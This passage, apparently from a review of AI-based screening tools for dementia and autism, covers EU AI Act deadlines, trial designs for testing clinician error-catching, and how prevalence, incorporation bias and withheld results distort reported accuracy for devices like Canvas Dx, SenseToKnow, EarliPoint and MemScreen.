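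Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The new date is 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are, or form part of, products covered by the laws in Annex I. Those laws include the medical device rules, so the later date will usually apply to diagnostic software.

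Article 86 covers only the uses in Annex III, so it would give patients no right to an explanation when a clinic's dementia test is high-risk only as a medical device. It might give them that right when a public authority uses a system to decide who is eligible for health care.

Many tools will not have to comply immediately even in August 2028, because systems already on the market by then are exempt until their developers significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. The amended law also requires the European Commission to specify, by August 2027, where device law already gives equal protection. The Commission can then limit overlapping duties, including those on transparency and oversight.

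LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports that the Commission went further in December 2025 and proposed moving medical devices from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, and device law would have to supply equivalent duties. The July 2026 regulation moved machinery to Section B but not medical devices.

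Developers also lack most of the technical standards for compliance. The first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an online timeline updated that month.

Article 14 is more realistic than a simple duty to explain, because it names automation bias as a danger. But knowing about automation bias may not prevent it. The July amendment also weakened a related duty on training, so organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

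The experiments give regulators little basis for assuming that clinicians will catch a tool's errors when they can see its reasons, though they don't rule it out. Regulators could ask developers to measure how often intended users correct the tool when it is wrong, much as they ask for the tool's sensitivity.

### A trial with deliberate errors

Researchers could test whether readable reasons help by giving clinicians real recordings and drawings from people whose diagnoses specialists had already established. The tool would be right about most of these people and wrong about the rest in known ways. For example, the transcript might be missing words, a correct count might be low because the person heard poorly, or a flag might be due to the person's schooling.

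The researchers would randomly assign clinicians to see the result alone, the result with a written explanation, or the result with named features linked to the recording. Some clinicians in each group would give their own opinion before seeing the result. Clinicians would have about as much time as in a normal appointment and would not know how many errors to expect.

One further group of clinicians should receive incorrect reasons, such as those from another patient. If they trust a screening result just as much with these reasons, they aren't using the reasons to check it. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* includes a small test of this kind, in which the researchers shuffled the reasons for a recommended insulin dose in ten cases without telling the clinicians.

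The main outcomes would be the share of wrong results that clinicians correct and the share of right results they overturn. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* uses similar measures, accuracy and agreement with incorrect suggestions, though it tests an AI assistant rather than explanations. Researchers should record time and confidence separately.

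A trial testing whether reasons help clinicians catch errors need not be huge. Suppose clinicians correct 30% of errors without reasons, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 45%. If each clinician sees four errors, and the correlation between the same clinician's responses is 0.1, the trial needs a little over 50 clinicians in each of two groups. Detecting an increase to only 35% would take about nine times as many.

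## What a screening tool must show in the clinic

Whether or not a tool is interpretable, the share of flagged people who are ill depends partly on how common the condition is among those tested. Developers often test their tools on groups in which a third or more of the people are ill, and clinics may then use them where the condition is far less common. A clinician there can correct every miscounted behaviour and still refer mostly healthy people.

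### The same tool with fewer patients

If $p$ is the share of people with the condition, the positive predictive value (PPV) is

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

The best version of Kang and colleagues' system found 18 of 25 patients and wrongly flagged 3 of 43 healthy people, a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 93%. Of the 21 people it flagged, 86% were patients. But patients made up 37% of that test group. Suppose instead that a clinic screens 1,000 older people, 50 of whom are affected:

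| | Affected | Unaffected |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 36 | 66 |
| Cleared | 14 | 884 |
| Total | 50 | 950 |

Only 36 of the 102 flagged people, or 35%, have the condition. The tool's error rates are the same as before, but there are now 19 unaffected people for every affected one. Of the people the tool clears, 98% are unaffected, compared with 95% of the whole group.

The probabilities printed in the clock-drawing rule list need the same correction. Its first rule gives a 94% chance of memory impairment if the minute hand points to the 10. Souillard-Mandar and colleagues derived this from 206 patients and 406 healthy volunteers, so the odds of impairment were already about one to two before anyone drew a clock. Dividing the final odds by these starting odds shows how much the mistake itself adds, and the result can then be applied to a clinic where 5% of people are impaired:

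$$\frac{0.94}{0.06} \div \frac{206}{406} \approx 31, \qquad 31 \times \frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 1.6$$

Odds of 1.6 to 1 are a probability of 62%. The published uncertainty range for the rule, 88% to 100%, becomes 43% to 100%.

The last rule in the list, which applies to people who match none of the others, gives a 33% chance of impairment. Patients made up 34% of the study, so reaching this rule barely changes the estimate of a person's risk. In the clinic, their chance of impairment would still be about 5%.

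### When the diagnosis uses the same test

These calculations use the accuracy found in each study without adjustment. That accuracy may be too high if the people who made the diagnosis relied on the same test that the tool scores, a problem called incorporation bias.

*CAtCh* (2025) uses labels that could cause it. Researchers recorded 157 primary care patients in Chicago describing a picture, and classified 28 as impaired because their MoCA scores were more than one standard deviation below the norm for their age and education. Picture description is not part of the MoCA, so the labels don't come from the descriptions that a tool would analyse. But a program that scored the MoCA correctly would be 100% accurate on these patients by definition, even if the MoCA were a poor test for dementia.

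The overlap is usually only partial. For *CogPic* (2026), another collection of picture descriptions, neurologists diagnosed participants using medical histories, physical examinations and daily functioning as well as the MoCA and the Mini-Mental State Examination. If a tool scored either test, part of its agreement with the diagnoses would arise because that test had helped determine them.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. A recall test flags 28 of 40 people who really have dementia and clears 50 of 60 who don't. Assessors then label all 100 people as having dementia or not, and when the test result is wrong, they follow it half the time.

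| | Compared with the truth | Compared with the assessors' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 28 of 40 (70%) | 33 of 39 (85%) |
| Specificity | 50 of 60 (83%) | 56 of 61 (92%) |

The test looks much better because its mistakes have become mistakes in the labels too.

Kang and colleagues' results may have incorporation bias, because the paper doesn't say whether the assessors who labelled each person relied on the tests that the system scored. *Detecting Neurocognitive Disorders through Analyses of Topic Evolution and Cross-modal Consistency* (2025) describes another collection of Cantonese recordings from the same university, which includes a specialist neurological assessment of each of its 758 participants. If Kang and colleagues' labels also came from specialists, and those specialists hadn't seen the test scores, the results don't have this bias. If the assessors used the scores,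 the true sensitivity and specificity are probably lower than 72% and 93%, and fewer than 35% of the people flagged in the example above would have the condition.

The bias could also have given the system an advantage over BERT, which didn't receive the recall scores. Tools that score standard tests are especially prone to this bias because clinicians use those tests too.

Researchers could make the diagnosis less dependent on the screening test by having clinicians use a different word list, or by following people for several years to see who declines. They can't tell clinicians to ignore memory, since memory loss is central to most dementia diagnoses.

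A more basic problem in some studies is that the diagnosis itself is uncertain. *Improved automatic speech-based cognitive assessment using neuropsychologically calibrated diagnostic labels* (2026) reports that only 6 of the 25 people with dementia in its training data came from clinically confirmed sources. The other 19 came through routes such as volunteer registries and social media, but the researchers restricted their test group to people with clinically confirmed diagnoses.

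### Clear cases and healthy volunteers

Accuracy also looks better when researchers compare obvious patients with unusually healthy people. The healthy group in CogPic had no memory complaints and no history of major neurological, psychiatric or metabolic disorders. Urian and colleagues trained a new digital screener on 2,859 healthy people from a company's database and 1,856 patients from neurology clinics. Many of the people without dementia who take a memory test in a doctor's surgery do so because they are worried about their memory. Some are depressed or have other illnesses that affect their scores. A study that leaves these people out avoids many of the false alarms a clinic would get.

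The effect is easy to see in *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device* (Megerian, Dey and colleagues, 2022), which did include difficult cases. The study tested Canvas Dx, which helps clinicians diagnose autism in children aged 18 to 72 months. A parent answers a questionnaire and uploads two short home videos, which trained analysts score. A clinician answers a second questionnaire. Software combines the answers using many decision trees and reports that the child is autistic, is not autistic, or can't be classified.

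All the children were there because a parent or clinician was concerned about their development. A specialist diagnosed each child, and at least one other specialist reviewed the diagnosis without knowing the device's result. The table shows the number of children with each result.

| Device's result | Autistic | Another developmental or behavioural condition | Neurotypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 0 |
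| Undecided | 58 | 206 | 26 |
| Negative | 1 | 42 | 14 |

All 15 false alarms were in children with another condition, such as a language disorder. Among the children who got a definite result, specificity was 74% for those with other conditions and 100% for neurotypical children. If the researchers had compared autistic children only with neurotypical ones, they would have reported perfect specificity.

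### Results that a tool withholds

Canvas Dx gave no definite result for 290 of the 425 children in the study, or 68.2%. Its sensitivity of 98.4% and specificity of 78.9% apply only to the other 135. It identified 63 of the 122 autistic children in the study, or 51.6%.

In the study by Megerian and colleagues, the device identified 51.6% of the autistic children. They present this figure as the sensitivity the device would have if it could not withhold a result. This is too pessimistic, because it counts every autistic child who received no result as missed, and a device that had to choose would get some of them right.

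Withholding a result is sensible when a specialist can take over. The tool can still save some families a long wait, since about a third of the children in the study got an answer. But withholding results in difficult cases can raise a tool's reported accuracy, so a sensitivity figure means little unless the developer also reports how many people got no result.

The share of undecided results has been lower in later use. *Digital Mental Health*, a review of authorised products, reports that after Canvas Dx went on sale, it gave a definite result to 63.0% of 254 children, with a PPV of 92.4%. Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu (2026), in *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool*, tried it on 28 children at a specialist clinic in Washington. It gave 22 of them a definite result and was right about 16 of the 17 who were autistic and 4 of the 5 who were not. Because the second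 group had only five children, the 95% confidence interval for specificity is wide, from 38% to 96%.

### Screening toddlers at routine check-ups

Canvas Dx is for children who have already caused concern, whereas SenseToKnow, a tablet app from Duke University, is meant for screening toddlers in general. In *Early detection of autism using digital behavioral phenotyping* (2023), Perochon, Di Martino and colleagues tested the app on 475 children aged 17 to 36 months at routine visits to four primary care clinics. For about ten minutes, each child watched short films and popped bubbles on the tablet while its camera recorded them. Someone standing behind the child called their name three times. The app measured 23 named behaviours, such as how quickly the child turned round when called and how much time they spent looking at people rather than objects.

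Later, 49 of the children received an autism diagnosis. The study's main result, a sensitivity of 87.8% and a specificity of 80.8%, comes from comparing autistic children only with neurotypical ones, leaving out 98 children who had developmental or language delays without autism. With them included, sensitivity was 81.6% and specificity was 80.5%.

The PPV of 40.6% also leaves out those 98 children and depends on how common autism was in the study. Perochon and colleagues estimate that it would fall to 8.8% in a population where 2% of children are autistic. Yet they compare the unadjusted 40.6% with the 14.6% PPV of a standard parent questionnaire in a study of more than 25,000 children in primary care, where the figures imply that about 2% were autistic. The next table applies the published sensitivity and specificity of each method to 1,000 toddlers, 20 of whom are autistic.

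| Method | Autistic children found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| SenseToKnow | 18 | 188 |
| Parent questionnaire | 8 | 49 |

The app would find more than twice as many autistic children but raise nearly four times as many false alarms. That might be worthwhile if follow-up is quick, but it does not mean that the app's warnings are more reliable.

Perochon and colleagues could not fully evaluate every child, so they evaluated only those who had a positive questionnaire or whose parent or clinician had a concern. They checked the other children's medical records up to the age of four. If everyone overlooked an autistic child, the study would have counted that child as neurotypical and marked the app wrong for flagging them and right for missing them. *Autism Screening in the First Year and Beyond* describes a better design for 2,005 children, in which researchers also assessed about 10%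 of those who had screened negative at every age.

The app's named measurements did not ensure that it worked equally well for everyone. It correctly cleared 82.7% of neurotypical White children but only 53.6% (15 of 28) of neurotypical Black children. The second group is small, and Perochon and colleagues call for larger studies. One obvious check is whether the face-tracking software measures all children equally accurately.

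The app's decision is also hard to follow because the app averages the output of 1,000 models, each made of many small decision trees. Perochon and colleagues used SHAP to show which behaviours contributed to each child's result. About 35% of the contributions came from interactions between behaviours, so a clinician who read the 23 measurements one by one would miss much of what determined the result.

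### What the regulator required

The FDA authorised Canvas Dx in 2021 and created a category for devices that help diagnose autism in children. The classification order in the Federal Register (2022) requires developers to measure sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values against a reference method of diagnosis, and to show that the intended users can operate the device correctly. Developers must also explain in the labelling how they chose the cutoffs and state that the device is not a stand-alone diagnostic.

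Developers must also document the algorithm in enough technical detail for the regulator to examine it, but the model doesn't have to be one that a clinician can follow. Megerian and colleagues agreed with the FDA that Canvas Dx should have a PPV above 65% and a negative predictive value (the share of children with a negative result who aren't autistic) above 85%. They then adjusted how often it withholds a result to keep both values above these minimums.

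Those minimums depend on who uses the device. In the study, 47% of the children who got a definite result were autistic. If 10% were autistic, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 34%.

EarliPoint is in the same category, but its software produces a diagnosis by tracking where a child looks during videos of social scenes. The FDA first cleared it only for specialised centres and for children aged 16 to 30 months. Two later studies compared its results with expert diagnoses in children up to the age of seven. Innolitics' *EarliPoint Assessment*, a summary of the evidence given to the FDA, reports a sensitivity of 80.2% and a specificity of 81.3%. The FDA cleared the new version on 5 March 2026 as substantially equivalent to a device already on the market.

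With that accuracy, about 65% of positive results would be correct in a clinic where 30% of children are autistic, but only 8% in a general population where 2% are. EarliPoint is therefore better suited to its authorised use, with children already thought to be at risk, than to screening every child.

EarliPoint also reports scores for social disability, verbal ability and non-verbal ability. According to Innolitics, these stand in for scores on established tests, though they look like readable features. The software estimates a child's verbal ability from eye movements, so a clinician can't check that score by listening to the child.

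Canvas Dx and EarliPoint both analyse observable behaviour, but the FDA did not require their decisions to be interpretable. It mainly asked for evidence of accuracy and safe use. Two devices are too few to show whether greater transparency would have made authorisation easier.

In 2025, the FDA cleared a plan that lets the developer of Canvas Dx update its model and thresholds. According to Innolitics, the application still relied on the original study for its clinical evidence. A clinic that relies on the 2022 results would therefore need to know which version it is using.

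### A memory test with a published formula

MemScreen, a phone app for detecting mild cognitive impairment, is much more open. A patient learns 12 words, answers questions about dates, sums and clocks, and then tries to recognise the words. The app gives a score out of 34 and records the time taken. Dumurgier, Paquet and colleagues (2025), in *MemScreen*, combined the two in a formula for the probability of impairment:

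$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1.605 \,+\, 0.017 \times \text{seconds} \,-\, 0.267 \times \text{score})}}$$

The cutoff of 0.13 was chosen using data from 2,118 people in Whitehall II, a long-running study of former British civil servants, where sensitivity was 78.6% and specificity was 78.7%. At the same cutoff, among 303 patients at French memory clinics, sensitivity rose to 93.0% and specificity fell to 54.0%.

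The formula helps explain the change. Someone with a perfect score of 34 is flagged if they take longer than about 328 seconds. Half of the memory-clinic patients took more than 335 seconds, so the app would have flagged them whatever they scored. Even a clinic patient with the average score and time of those without the memory impairment would be flagged, with a predicted probability of 0.22. Anyone can work this out from the published formula and averages, and a clinic could use its own patients' results to choose a better cutoff. If the formula were secret, the clinic would see the false alarms but find it harder to tell that slowness was causing them.

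The definition of impairment also differed. In Whitehall II, participants counted as impaired if their combined score on three other tests was at least one standard deviation below the group's average. This avoids incorporation bias, but it labels roughly the lowest seventh of participants as impaired without a clinician's diagnosis. In the memory clinics, patients counted as impaired if they did poorly on a specific memory test. Dumurgier and colleagues designed MemScreen for primary care, but neither group was a sample of primary care patients.

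The right cutoff also depends on where a clinic uses the test. *Validation of the Japanese version of MemScreen* found a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 98% using the score alone, and 90% for both using the time alone. Time missed fewer impaired people, but if 5% of people were impaired, 32% of those flagged by time would be impaired, compared with 66% of those flagged by the score. For this reason, the Japanese researchers recommend high specificity for community screening.

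### Reporting standards and patients' health

Readers can spot most of these problems only if researchers report how they did the study. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting checklist, is for studies that develop or test prediction models, whether they use simple regression or machine learning. STARD-AI, from 2025, adapts an older checklist for diagnostic accuracy studies to AI. Under the older checklist, researchers already had to describe the reference standard, what information the people applying it had, and how they handled undecided results. Researchers who followed it would report whether the assessors had seen the recall scores. But these checklists cover only reporting, and a fully reported study can still compare the wrong groups.

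An accurate tool also has to lead to better care. None of the studies of SenseToKnow, Canvas Dx, EarliPoint or MemScreen described above measured whether patients' health or daily lives improved. The nearest evidence is on waiting times. *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device* describes how primary care clinicians used Canvas Dx, and Resnik and colleagues report that this shortened the time to diagnosis by several months compared with nearby specialist centres. An earlier diagnosis could matter a great deal for a young child if treatment also starts sooner, but not if the family then has to wait for treatment.

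The case for earlier detection is less clear for dementia, as the US Preventive Services Task Force found in its 2020 review of screening. A trial would need to randomly assign people or clinics to screening or usual care and follow everyone, including those whom the tool cleared. In the example of 1,000 older people, 36 might benefit from an earlier diagnosis, 66 would face worry and further tests for a condition they don't have, and 14 might put off seeing a doctor because they had tested negative.
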